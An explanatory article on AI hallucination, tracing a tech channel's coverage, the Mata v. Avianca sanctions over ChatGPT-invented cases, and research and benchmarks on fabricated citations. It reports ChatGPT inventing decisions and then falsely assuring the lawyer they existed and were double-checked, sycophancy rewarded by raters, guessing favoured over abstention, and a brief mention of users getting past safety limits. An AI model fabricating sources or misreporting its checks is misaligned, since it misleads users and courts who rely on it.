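# ColdFusion on AI hallucinations and the lawyers who cited cases invented by ChatGPT

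## ColdFusion and what it told viewers about unreliable chatbots

ColdFusion is a YouTube documentary channel on technology and business. Its creator and narrator, Dagogo Altraide, offers viewers "the cutting edge of the world around us" in a relaxed atmosphere, according to TheTVDB's *ColdFusion* (2020), an entry in an online database of television and web series. The channel is Australian and has 5.2 million subscribers, according to Summify's *ColdFusion*, a page from an automated video-summary service. Most episodes run between ten minutes and half an hour, and TheTVDB lists 32 to 42 for each year from 2017 to 2024. The channel also covers many subjects besides AI, and TheTVDB's list for 2025 includes episodes on Argentina's economic decline, the oil company BP and an artificial heart.

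The channel has covered ChatGPT since December 2022, a couple of weeks after OpenAI released it. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions in fluent prose. These models sometimes present false statements as fact, which is usually called hallucination. US Chief Justice John Roberts used the word in an annual report on the federal courts to warn about citations to nonexistent cases, according to the ABA Journal's *Will generative AI ever fix its hallucination problem*.

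In Mata v. Avianca, a man sued the airline in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had injured him on a flight. 404 Media's *Lawyers caught citing AI hallucinated cases call it a cautionary tale* recounts how his lawyers filed court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, stood by them after the judge questioned whether they existed, and were fined $5,000.

*Lawyers tell angry New York judge that A.I. tricked them into citing...* (Neumeister, 2023) reports the explanation the court heard in June 2023: "I did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases." No known transcript or summary shows Altraide discussing Mata. The explanation is still useful to compare with the channel's record, because ColdFusion had told a general audience half a year earlier that ChatGPT makes things up.

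### The warning of December 2022

Altraide released his first long video on ChatGPT on 16 December 2022. TheTVDB's *It’s Time to Pay Attention to A.I. (ChatGPT and Beyond)* (2022) gives the date and the channel's own description. Two machine-made summaries cover the contents, TwinMind's *It’s Time to Pay Attention to A.I. (ChatGPT and Beyond)* and Summify's page of the same name. Neither is a transcript, and the phrasing may be the software's, but they agree closely on the substance.

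The mood was excited. ChatGPT might let one person do the work of ten, and it had reached a million users in five days, which had taken Netflix 41 months. Some of the uses mentioned were legal. Somebody had successfully disputed a parking fine with ChatGPT's help, and a start-up, DoNotPay, was about to launch what it billed as the world's first robot lawyer. TwinMind also forecast that a few companies would train very large general models, start-ups would adapt those to whole fields such as medicine or law, and individual firms would tailor the result to themselves. A legal version would need knowledge of case law, practice in drafting documents and feedback from a firm's partners, but the lawyers in Mata put their questions to the general chatbot.

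The episode's explanation of the technology still holds up. The model predicts the next word in a sequence. OpenAI then had people rank several versions of an answer from best to worst, rewarded the model for moving towards the answers they preferred, and repeated the process. The model's knowledge stopped in 2021. It also could not browse the web, which matters a good deal to lawyers because it meant the model could not look up a case.

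The episode discussed hallucination separately. In an example that appears only in TwinMind's summary, ChatGPT claimed that a kilogram of beef weighs more than a kilogram of compressed air and defended the claim with a confident, completely wrong explanation. Both services' summaries include a warning about relying on chatbots. TwinMind's wording is "not suitable for important factual queries", which would include whether a legal precedent exists, and Summify has a similar line about critical applications.

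The episode's warning was plain, but it is less clear whether it would have stopped anybody. Viewers can see what is wrong with the beef answer without looking anything up, because a kilogram of anything weighs the same. An invented court decision, however, has parties, a court and a year, and it looks exactly like a real one until somebody searches for it. A viewer who concluded that ChatGPT sometimes says silly things could easily have gone on trusting the answers that did not look silly.

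The warning's placement probably softened it too. In TwinMind's outline, it comes late, after a long list of uses, and next to complaints that ChatGPT was wordy, slow and short on humour. Altraide expected major improvement within two years. In that account, false answers were one more flaw in a young product. The more alarming material concerned people who meant harm, such as those behind a fake New York Times website full of machine-written articles, or users who got around the safety limits and obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail. Neither summary suggests that the episode dwelt on the harm to a professional who asks an honest question and gets a fabricated answer.

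### Bias, hype and other worries, 2023 and 2024

The episodes that followed covered other subjects. One from February 2023 was about political bias in ChatGPT. The description in TheTVDB's *ChatGPT Has A Serious Problem* (2023) also mentions "wild stories" about the new chatbot in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, "going off the rails". Bias and invention are separate faults, and an answer can have one without the other. A made-up decision about an airline's liability, for example, need not be politically biased.

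By late March, ColdFusion was excited about AI again. TheTVDB's description of *AI is Evolving Faster Than You Think* (2023) refers to "the two weeks that changed the world", which included the arrival of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard. On 30 May, shortly before the Mata hearing, the channel released a profile of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In TheTVDB's description of *Who is the Man Behind ChatGPT?* (2023), Altraide notes that he had covered the company since 2017 and leaves open whether Altman will turn out to be a hero or a villain. The description does not mention false answers.

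An April 2024 episode took a broader sceptical look at how technology companies mislead the public about AI. Chaindesk's *AI Deception*, another machine summary, lists the episode's main examples, including the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. Another was Amazon's Just Walk Out, which let shoppers leave without scanning their goods while a thousand people in India watched and labelled video to get the bills right. The episode also criticised "AI washing", which means overstating the AI in a product to attract investors.

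This is a complaint about sellers. A viewer who took it seriously would read a chatbot's advertising more carefully, but would not learn much about when to doubt a particular answer. The complaint is not a rejection of the technology either. TheTVDB's *AI Deception* (2024) describes the truth about whether AI is a scam as "somewhere in the middle". Episode Calendar's *ColdFusion* supports this reading, since it lists an admiring-sounding episode from the same year on ChatGPT's new voice and another on scientists who used AI to detect cancer from a drop of blood.

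### Why people stop checking

The episode that comes closest to the Mata problem is *AI is Making You Dumber. Here's Why* (Altraide, 2025), which appeared on 28 April 2025. Its description calls AI "the first technology to do the thinking for us" and asks what that does to people. The fullest account of the episode is blogger Massa Medi's *Is AI Making Us Dumber?*. This retelling is loose and misspells the names of two people it discusses, so its quotations are best taken as approximate. Summify's *Is AI Making Us Dumber?* confirms the main argument.

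That argument starts with cognitive offloading, the handing over of mental work to a device. A 2020 study had found weaker spatial memory in heavy users of GPS navigation, who had not noticed the decline in themselves. A survey of more than 600 people then found something similar for AI: heavy users leaned on it to solve problems and make decisions, and evaluated things less critically. (A survey like this has trouble separating cause from effect. People who dislike checking may simply use AI more.)

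The episode next argued that AI answers are unreliable, which makes offloading a bigger problem. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, had called Barack Obama the first Muslim commander in chief and recommended eating a rock a day. According to Medi, 70% of people trusted AI news summaries, while a BBC investigation had found flaws in more than half of them. Those figures describe the products of early 2025 and will be out of date. The episode was mainly about this gap between trust and accuracy, which was also the Mata lawyers' problem, since they trusted ChatGPT far more than its accuracy justified.

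Altraide turns to two computer scientists to explain the errors. In Medi's account, Geoffrey Hinton calls ChatGPT an "idiot savant" that cannot tell truth from lies, because its training data are inconsistent and it tries to predict what someone might say next. Thomas Dietterich says that language models are statistical models, not knowledge bases, and that they answer at length and rarely refuse a question.

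Dietterich's remark explains a fabricated citation better than inconsistent data does. Inconsistent data can explain confusion over a disputed fact, when texts disagree, but a court case that never happened is in none of the texts. A program that rarely refuses will respond to a request for a precedent whether or not one exists. The episode also covered model collapse, the decline in quality when models are trained on the output of other models. That is a concern about future systems, and it does little to explain ChatGPT's output to two lawyers in 2023.

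The episode did include a legal example, though it came from policing. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery after facial-recognition software matched her to an old mugshot. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. As in Mata, people acted on a machine's suggestion as if somebody had already confirmed it, although Woodruff's case involved no language model or invented documents.

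Altraide advised viewers to treat AI as a companion and be skeptical of its answers. He supported this with two historical examples. When VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, appeared in 1979, it made accountants who understood the basics far more productive. Teachers who protested against calculators in 1988 wanted children to learn arithmetic first and were not asking for a ban.

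The comparison with a spreadsheet holds only in part. A spreadsheet given the right figures always returns the right total, so an accountant who knows the trade can rely on it. A chatbot may invent an answer even to a good question. Expertise also does not protect the user in the same way, since even an experienced lawyer cannot know every decided case or spot a false one by its style. To avoid their mistake, the Mata lawyers needed to find each decision in a legal database and read it before filing, not just take the chatbot's answers with a grain of salt.

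### A change of emphasis

ColdFusion's descriptions of its AI videos are much milder than the titles, which are meant to attract clicks and suggest that the channel had turned against AI. In the description of its September 2025 video, in TheTVDB's *Replacing Humans with AI is Going Horribly Wrong* (2025), the channel acknowledges that AI has disrupted some kinds of work before turning to companies that rushed in and regretted it. In the description of its February 2026 video, in TheTVDB's *AI Fails at 96% of Jobs (New Study)* (2026), it responds to the claim that AI is among the most transformative technologies of the century with "That may be so, but just not yet." That video reported a study that compared AI with humans on paid work, and the 96% figure applies only to the systems that researchers had tested by then.

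Altraide held a similar view in December 2022, when the first episode warned that ChatGPT was limited and often got facts wrong, but also presented it as the start of something enormous. He already expected AI to begin as an assistant to professionals. He later changed how much weight he gave each of these points and who he thought should deal with the errors. In 2022 he treated them as a limitation that developers would probably reduce within a couple of years. By 2025 he thought users had to apply their own judgement, because the models could not assess their own competence.

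The idea of a Knowledge Age appears in both episodes and shows the shift between them more clearly than their titles do. In 2022 Altraide proposed that the world was leaving the Information Age for a Knowledge Age, in which AI makes sense of information for people. According to TwinMind, that episode also suggested that merely imitating skill and understanding might be enough. In Medi's account of the 2025 episode, the Knowledge Age should empower people if the knowledge is reliable.

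## Mata v. Avianca from the first filing to the sanctions

Mata v. Avianca began as a routine injury claim with a deadline problem. According to his lawyers' brief, LoDuca's *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023), Roberto Mata was flying from San Salvador to New York on 27 August 2019 when an Avianca employee hit his left knee with a metal snack cart. Mata sued in a New York state court in July 2020, two months after Avianca had filed for bankruptcy. US law automatically halts lawsuits against a bankrupt company. The two sides dropped the suit in January 2022, after the airline had emerged from bankruptcy, and Mata filed a new one on 2 February.

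By then almost two and a half years had passed since the flight. New York allows three years for a negligence claim, but the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airlines' liability for international flights, allows only two. Avianca moved the case to the federal court in Manhattan and in January 2023 asked Judge P. Kevin Castel to dismiss it because it was filed too late. To avoid dismissal, Mata had to persuade the judge either that New York's limit applied or that the bankruptcy had paused the treaty's time limit, which lawyers call tolling.

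### How ChatGPT came into the case

Steven Schwartz, Mata's lawyer, had spent about thirty years at Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, a small firm that handled injury and workers' compensation claims, mostly in state courts. He could not appear in the Manhattan federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca became the lawyer of record while Schwartz continued to do the work.

The firm did not subscribe to Westlaw or LexisNexis, the big legal databases. It used a cheaper one, Fastcase, but a billing error had cut off full searches of federal cases, according to *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), the brief defending Schwartz and the firm. Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from his college-aged children and had read articles praising AI tools for lawyers. He assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine".

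*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) quotes some of the prompts from the surviving log of Schwartz's conversation with ChatGPT. Schwartz first told it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant". The answer supported the argument but cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases", and the chatbot, as Castel put it, "complied by making them up". Schwartz did not ask in any of the quoted prompts whether a court had decided the point the other way.

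Schwartz wrote the brief from excerpts that ChatGPT gave him, without having the full text of any of the decisions. LoDuca checked the brief's style and grammar but did not look at any of the cases. He signed it under penalty of perjury and filed it on 1 March 2023.

### The invented Varghese decision

The brief's main authority on tolling was a decision called Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, which it cited as "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)". The citation refers to page 1339 in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts. The brackets give the court, here the Eleventh Circuit in the south-eastern United States, and the year. Every part of the citation had the right form. Below it, the brief set out a long quotation in which the appeals court agreed with the point Mata needed to establish, that a bankruptcy pauses the treaty's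 time limit.

The address actually belongs to J.D. v. Azar, a decision of a different appeals court. The docket number on the text that the lawyers later produced belongs to another unrelated case, and the Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that nobody named Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010. The text also names three real judges as the panel, one of whom sits on another circuit. (Visiting judges do sometimes sit on such panels, and Maulsby and colleagues pointed to an asterisk beside the name that could have suggested this.)

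The contents are much worse than the cover. The case starts as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then turns into Anish Varghese's complaint that an airline refused to let him board an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. Anish files for one kind of bankruptcy as a tactic and is later in another kind without explanation. The text breaks off without a conclusion. Several of the decisions it cites do not exist, and others, such as In re Rimstat, which is about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct, are real but irrelevant to the points they are cited for.

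Schwartz could not have seen all of this when he wrote the brief, since he had only excerpts, and the passage he quoted reads smoothly. But he could have checked the case without judging its prose, because he knew of free websites where anyone can enter a citation and read the decision. He told Castel that he had looked for the full Varghese opinion and could not find it. It is unclear from his testimony whether he looked before the March filing or only before the next one, in April.

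### From the airline's reply to the admission

Avianca's lawyers answered on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. They had found neither the Varghese decision "nor any case bearing any resemblance to it", as quoted in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (Willison, 2023), a software developer's timeline of the court file. They also noticed that Varghese relied on Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, described as a 2008 Eleventh Circuit decision. The real Zicherman was a 1996 Supreme Court decision that had come up through the New York courts and did not address the time limit.

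The reply gave a specific warning, but LoDuca forwarded it to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and, by his own account, assumed ChatGPT had found the cases somewhere, perhaps among unpublished decisions. Neither man withdrew the brief or explained anything to the court.

Castel then searched for the cases himself and could not find several of them. On 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for another week, saying he was on vacation. In fact Schwartz was the one away, and the false excuse helped hide who had done the research.

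LoDuca's answer of 25 April, *Response in Opposition to Motion* (LoDuca, 2023), had eight texts attached. Two were real decisions that Schwartz had printed from Fastcase. He had gone back to ChatGPT for copies of the other six. In the affidavit, LoDuca warned that the texts might be incomplete and offered "only what is made available by online database", without naming the database. He also said, without further explanation, that he could not locate Zicherman. Willison noticed that five of the attachments were scanned screenshots with a button from ChatGPT's interface visible.

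Avianca told the court the next day that it still could not find many of the cases. On 4 May, in an *Order to Show Cause* (Castel, 2023), the judge called the situation "an unprecedented circumstance" and gave LoDuca until 26 May to explain in writing why he should not face sanctions.

The court first learned of ChatGPT's role on 25 May, from Schwartz's *Affidavit* (2023). Schwartz accepted the blame for failing to confirm the cases, denied any intent to deceive and said that LoDuca had taken no part in the research. He attached screenshots of his questions to the chatbot. According to Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT*, a law firm's account, he asked whether Varghese was a real case, what the source was, and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT apologised for the earlier confusion and replied that Varghese "does indeed exist" and was available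 on Westlaw and LexisNexis. It also referred to "double-checking", which, as Willison points out, it had no way of doing.

The date of that exchange became a problem for Schwartz. In his May affidavit, he presented the answers as assurances that had misled him. But in a second statement, on 6 June, he said he had asked only after the judge's order of 4 May, when he already strongly suspected that Varghese was invented, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion. The defence brief contains both accounts. According to one passage, Schwartz already understood that Varghese did not exist when he asked, but according to another six pages later, he saw no need to doubt the reply.

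### The hearing and the lawyers' defence

Weiser and Schweber (2023) reported in the New York Times article *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* that close to 70 people packed the courtroom on 8 June. LoDuca admitted that he had read none of the cases and had done nothing to make sure they existed. According to Inner City Press's live notes, he described his duty as "To be factual and truthful" and said that he had relied on Schwartz.

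Castel read part of Varghese aloud and asked Schwartz whether they could agree that it was "legal gibberish". Schwartz replied that he had thought it was confusing because the excerpts came from different parts of the case, according to Fortune (2023). The judge also questioned him about his sworn statement that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research. Schwartz conceded that, after Fastcase failed him, he had done no other research for ChatGPT to supplement. Castel later illustrated the point in a footnote with the scene from Alice in Wonderland in which the March Hare offers Alice more tea and she objects that she has not had any yet.

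The defence was stronger than these exchanges suggest. Maulsby and colleagues argued that the judge could punish Schwartz only if he had actually known that the cases were false, and they cited one of Castel's own earlier rulings in support. Schwartz had not known. The tool was new, the legal press was full of praise for it, and the only warning on its home page was that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information", which is true of any web search. Clearer warnings existed, including ColdFusion's December 2022 episode, but nothing suggests that Schwartz had come across one. A deliberate fraud also made little sense, because any lawyer would have expected the other side to look up the cases.

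That last argument is persuasive about the March brief but less so about the April affidavit. Schwartz prepared the affidavit after Avianca had reported that it could not find the cases. He later testified that he thought at the time that the court had also looked for them and failed. His lawyers conceded that these inquiries should have been a red flag and that he could have asked a law library or a colleague with Westlaw access, but they maintained that he had shown poor judgement, not bad faith.

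### Rule 11 and the finding of bad faith

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing or otherwise presents it certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer may therefore be wrong, or make an argument that is unlikely to succeed, without breaking the rule. But an invented decision is not existing law and does not support an argument for new law. Since 1993 the certification has also covered "later advocating" a paper, so a lawyer who learns that a filing is baseless cannot keep relying on it.

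When the opposing side asks for sanctions, the lawyer gets 21 days to withdraw the paper, and a judge may afterwards punish conduct that was merely unreasonable. Castel raised the matter himself, so the lawyers had no such grace period. To make up for that, the federal appeals court for New York requires a judge who starts the process to find subjective bad faith, a harder test that looks at the lawyer's state of mind.

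Both sides accepted that test but disagreed about what met it. The defence argued that only actual knowledge did. In his opinion of 22 June, Castel held that conscious avoidance could count as knowledge. Conscious avoidance requires more than carelessness or foolishness. The person must be aware that a fact is very probably true and choose not to confirm it.

Castel applied this to each man separately. Schwartz had been unable to find Varghese or Zicherman, and he did not disclose the first failure or explain the second. Castel wrote that "poor and sloppy research" would only have been unreasonable, but Schwartz had facts that pointed to a high probability that the cases did not exist. Castel also held against him his claim about "supplementing" his research and his changing story about the screenshots. LoDuca had signed the March brief without any inquiry, sworn to an April affidavit that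 he knew nothing about, and lied about the vacation. The firm was jointly responsible, as Rule 11 normally requires.

The popular account, in which a chatbot fooled a lawyer, is a fair description of Schwartz's first mistake. He told the hearing that he "continued to be duped by ChatGPT", and his lawyers wrote that the program would "in essence, defraud him". Castel did not find that Schwartz knew in March that the cases were fake. In late May, before the hearing, Willison had found it surprisingly hard to make ChatGPT expand Varghese into a full decision without obvious warnings, and he wondered whether Schwartz had deliberately obtained the longer texts to cover up an innocent error. Castel's opinion contains no such finding.

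Castel opened his opinion by writing that there is "nothing inherently improper" about a lawyer using a reliable AI tool. At the hearing, according to the law firm Seyfarth, he remarked that ChatGPT had done what Schwartz asked, and stressed that he was concerned with the lawyers' conduct after Avianca's warning of 15 March. If they had come clean soon after that warning, or after his April orders, he wrote, "the record now would look quite different".

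The judge punished more than the cover-up. LoDuca had already acted in bad faith when he signed the March brief without checking anything, before anyone had questioned a case. His violation had little to do with AI, since he did not know that Schwartz had used ChatGPT and would have broken the same rule if a careless junior had made up the citations.

### The penalty and Mata's claim

Rule 11 limits a sanction to what will deter the lawyers and others like them. Castel ordered the two men and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. He accepted that their remorse was sincere and noted that they had clean records, had not acted for financial gain and had already suffered heavy publicity. The firm had arranged its own AI training and Avianca had not asked for its legal costs, so he ordered neither.

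Castel also ordered the lawyers to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of a fake decision. They had to send each judge his opinion, the hearing transcript and the fake decision attributed to that judge. Castel did not require an apology, because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology". On 5 July, Konnath (2023) reported in *Attys Behind ChatGPT Fiasco Apologize To Client, 7 Judges* that the lawyers had apologised anyway, in letters to Mata and seven judges.

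The letters addressed one of several harms Castel described. Fake decisions attach real judges' names to nonsense, waste the other side's money and may tempt a future litigant to pretend that a genuine ruling is fake. They also spread easily. The first version of the defence lawyers' brief listed three of the invented cases among its authorities, an error the lawyers quickly caught and corrected.

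Mata lost his case in a separate ruling. According to Lexplug's summary of the decision, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Castel held that the treaty's two-year limit is a condition of having a claim, so a bankruptcy cannot extend it. That limit had expired on 28 August 2021, five months before the second suit.

A real court had already ruled on the same question. In *Ireland v. AMR Corporation et al* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York dismissed the case of a passenger who argued that American Airlines' bankruptcy had given him more time to sue under the Montreal Convention. ChatGPT gave Schwartz invented support for a position that this neighbouring federal court had rejected. Finding *Ireland* would probably not have saved Mata's claim, but it would have shown his lawyers what they had to argue against, and Rule 11 would have let them argue in good faith that the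 earlier court was wrong.

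## Why a language model invents a court case

A language model learns the form of a legal citation more easily than the facts in it. ColdFusion's 2022 episode explained that such a model predicts the next word. More exactly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to give every possible next token a probability, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

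### How a citation takes shape

Suppose a lawyer asks a language model for an appeals court decision about an airline. The training text contains many American citations, and nearly all of them follow one pattern. The citation is likely to begin with a surname and "v.", and given the question, an airline's name probably follows. After that come a volume number, "F.3d", a page number, and a court and year in brackets. Each choice narrows the ones after it. Volume numbers rise over time, so a model can even learn which years go with which volumes. The Varghese citation pairs volume 925 with 2019, and that volume does contain decisions from that year.

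No rule connects a passenger's surname with the page number 1339, so a model can learn the link only from its training text, where a minor decision may appear once or never. Unless the model responds that the page number is unknown, it has to produce some number, and hundreds fit the pattern equally well. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the parts of the citation have ever appeared together. A model can invent quotations the same way, because training on many judicial opinions enables it to write a paragraph that sounds like a judge's on whatever point the user wants supported.

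*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by three OpenAI researchers and one from Georgia Tech, gives a simpler example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Three chatbots asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation each gave a different wrong title, any of which could have belonged to a real thesis in the field.

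### Asking the chatbot to confirm its answer

Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real, and it replied that it was. That reply was weak evidence, because a chatbot without search has no more information the second time than it had the first. It generates the confirmation from the same learned patterns as the citation, and the confirmation has to fit a conversation that now includes the citation. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found in *HalluHard*, a test built on three-turn conversations, that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers.

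According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), training can also push a chatbot to agree with users, because the human raters who rank its answers prefer ones that agree with them. But the paper also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably good at estimating their own accuracy on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

A confirmation is therefore usually weak evidence that a case is real. If a chatbot confirmed 95% of real cases and 80% of invented ones, a "yes" would raise the chance that a case was real from 50% to only 54%. Asking again in a fresh conversation is somewhat better, because details that change between answers, like Kalai's birthdays, are probably invented, though consistent details could still be wrong.

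### Why training rewards a guess

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant and try to reduce its false answers. Kalai and colleagues explain why false statements arise in pretraining and why they survive post-training.

Their argument about pretraining compares writing with judging. Take a collection of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and use the model to sort them. Any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability counts as valid, and the rest count as errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write badly:

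*share of errors in what it writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it sorts wrongly − two corrections*

One correction is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays or page numbers. The other is small when the model is calibrated, meaning that it gives the more likely statements about as much total probability as they have in the training text. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models.

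The proof also gives an estimate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appeared. Citations of obscure cases look a lot like birthdays in this respect, although the paper does not measure them. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so a model can make these mistakes even without the inconsistent data that Hinton blamed in ColdFusion's 2025 episode, though such data can add to them.

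Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", which researchers call abstention, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain.

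The penalty for a wrong answer determines how sure a model should be before it answers. With a one-point penalty, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure. A nine-point penalty raises the threshold to 90%, which is closer to what a lawyer would want, and a guess with a 20% chance of being right then loses seven points on average. Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state the threshold in the instructions and to change the popular tests, because one more specialised test of hallucination would have little influence. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

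This shows that guessing is the best strategy under such marking. It does not measure how much of any real model's behaviour comes from the marking, and human raters may matter as much. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a plausible fabrication can earn a higher reward in training than admitting ignorance.

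### Legal questions in 2024

Two studies with Stanford researchers measured hallucination in law soon after Mata. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked general chatbots factual questions about real federal cases, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion, and compared the answers with the records. The best model, GPT-4, was wrong 58% of the time, and Meta's Llama 2 was wrong 88%. The models were also poor at predicting their own errors and often accepted a false legal premise in the question.

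By then, legal publishers were selling tools that used retrieval, meaning that the program first searches a collection of documents and then writes an answer from what it finds. Publishers advertised these tools as "eliminating" hallucinations or promised "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh and Surani (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* with more than 200 legal questions. They registered their plan in advance so that they could not adjust it to suit the results. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, which was less often than GPT-4 alone but far more often than advertised.

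Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on practical guides, when Westlaw's own tool was the right one for case law. The researchers had asked for access to that tool and not received it. When they later got access, the tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools tested. The company also said its own tests, based on how customers used the product, showed about 90% accuracy. LexisNexis replied that it had promised real linked citations, not perfect answers.

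Both companies had a point. The researchers included trick questions with false premises, so the rates they measured do not describe ordinary legal research. A link to a real decision would have prevented the invented citations in Mata. But a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" will probably expect the linked decision to support the sentence next to it, and quite often the decisions did not.

### What newer tests count

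These tools and models are now old, and newer results are much better on some measures. But "hallucination rate" has several meanings, so the figures are not interchangeable.

HalluHard is the test closest to a lawyer's problem. Fan and colleagues took legal questions from the Stanford work and from bar exams, added questions on medicine, research and coding, and told the models to cite sources. They split the answers, except those on coding, into single claims. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source did not exist, was cited with wrong details, or did not support the claim. The table gives the percentage of hallucinations for two leading models of late 2025.

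| Model | Legal, no search | Legal, with web search | All subjects, no search | All subjects, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 33.5 | 35.6 | 53.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 33.0 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Web search helped overall, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on legal questions. The results on research questions suggest why search leaves so many errors. Search is good at establishing that a document exists, but the model must still read it and report it correctly. On the research questions, search cut Opus's bad references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still lacked support in the source cited. GPT-5.2's bad references fell to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims lacked support. This was partly because the models could find papers but not open the PDF files.

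Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about obscure real works and about works they had invented. The models were more likely to decline to answer questions about the invented works, perhaps because a title that never appeared in the training text is easier to recognise as unknown than one that appeared rarely. This tendency might not have helped Schwartz, because his first requests left ChatGPT to supply the case names.

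Ordinary questions produce far fewer errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports incorrect claim rates of 4.5% for the thinking version of GPT-5, its 2025 model, and 12.9% for the older GPT-4o, both with web browsing. HalluHard's questions are deliberately difficult, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The best evidence of progress since then comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, tests factual recall in law and other fields. It takes off a point for each wrong answer and nothing for abstaining, as in the second version of the guessing example. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero on the original test (Artificial Analysis, 2025), meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now scores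 54 out of 100, even though the new version dropped the easiest questions.

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, including those it answered partially or declined to answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, which is 4% of the questions it failed to get right, not 4% of all its answers. A more accurate model can still give more wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its overall score of 46 implies about 22 wrong answers in every 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's results imply about 59 right answers and only 5 wrong ones, which makes it safer for a lawyer who won't check its answers.

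OpenAI's figures need the same care. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which the model scored 4.2%, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark appears to count misleading claims about the model's own abilities rather than false claims about the world. The accompanying safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reports a test of factual accuracy based on conversations in which users had reported an error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, but conversations selected this way are harder than normal ones. In another test, OpenAI gave the models a task that needed web search while the search tool was unavailable. Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave the problem unmentioned.

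The newest models invent fewer references, but models that people use still invent some. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that ten models fabricated between 11.4% and 56.8% of their academic references. The ten included small, cheap models such as GPT-5-mini, which did best. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report on a Stanford study, Губайловский writes that the newest models hardly ever invent references but have become more likely to agree with users.

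Language models also sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, with plausible names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named by five models did not exist, no better than the best model of 2024. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per package named but the lowest rate per response, because it refused almost a third of the requests.

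Most of these tests grade single answers or short conversations, while AI agents now carry out legal work over many steps. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) introduces a test for such work that covers memory errors, in which an agent fails to retain an earlier step or recalls it incorrectly. Artificial Analysis also runs a set of 120 legal tasks in which a piece of work gets no credit if it contains even one material hallucination, which is much closer to how a court would treat a brief.

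### Is it just predicting the next word?

The popular explanation is right about the thing that mattered most to Schwartz: ChatGPT could write a perfect-looking citation without looking anything up.

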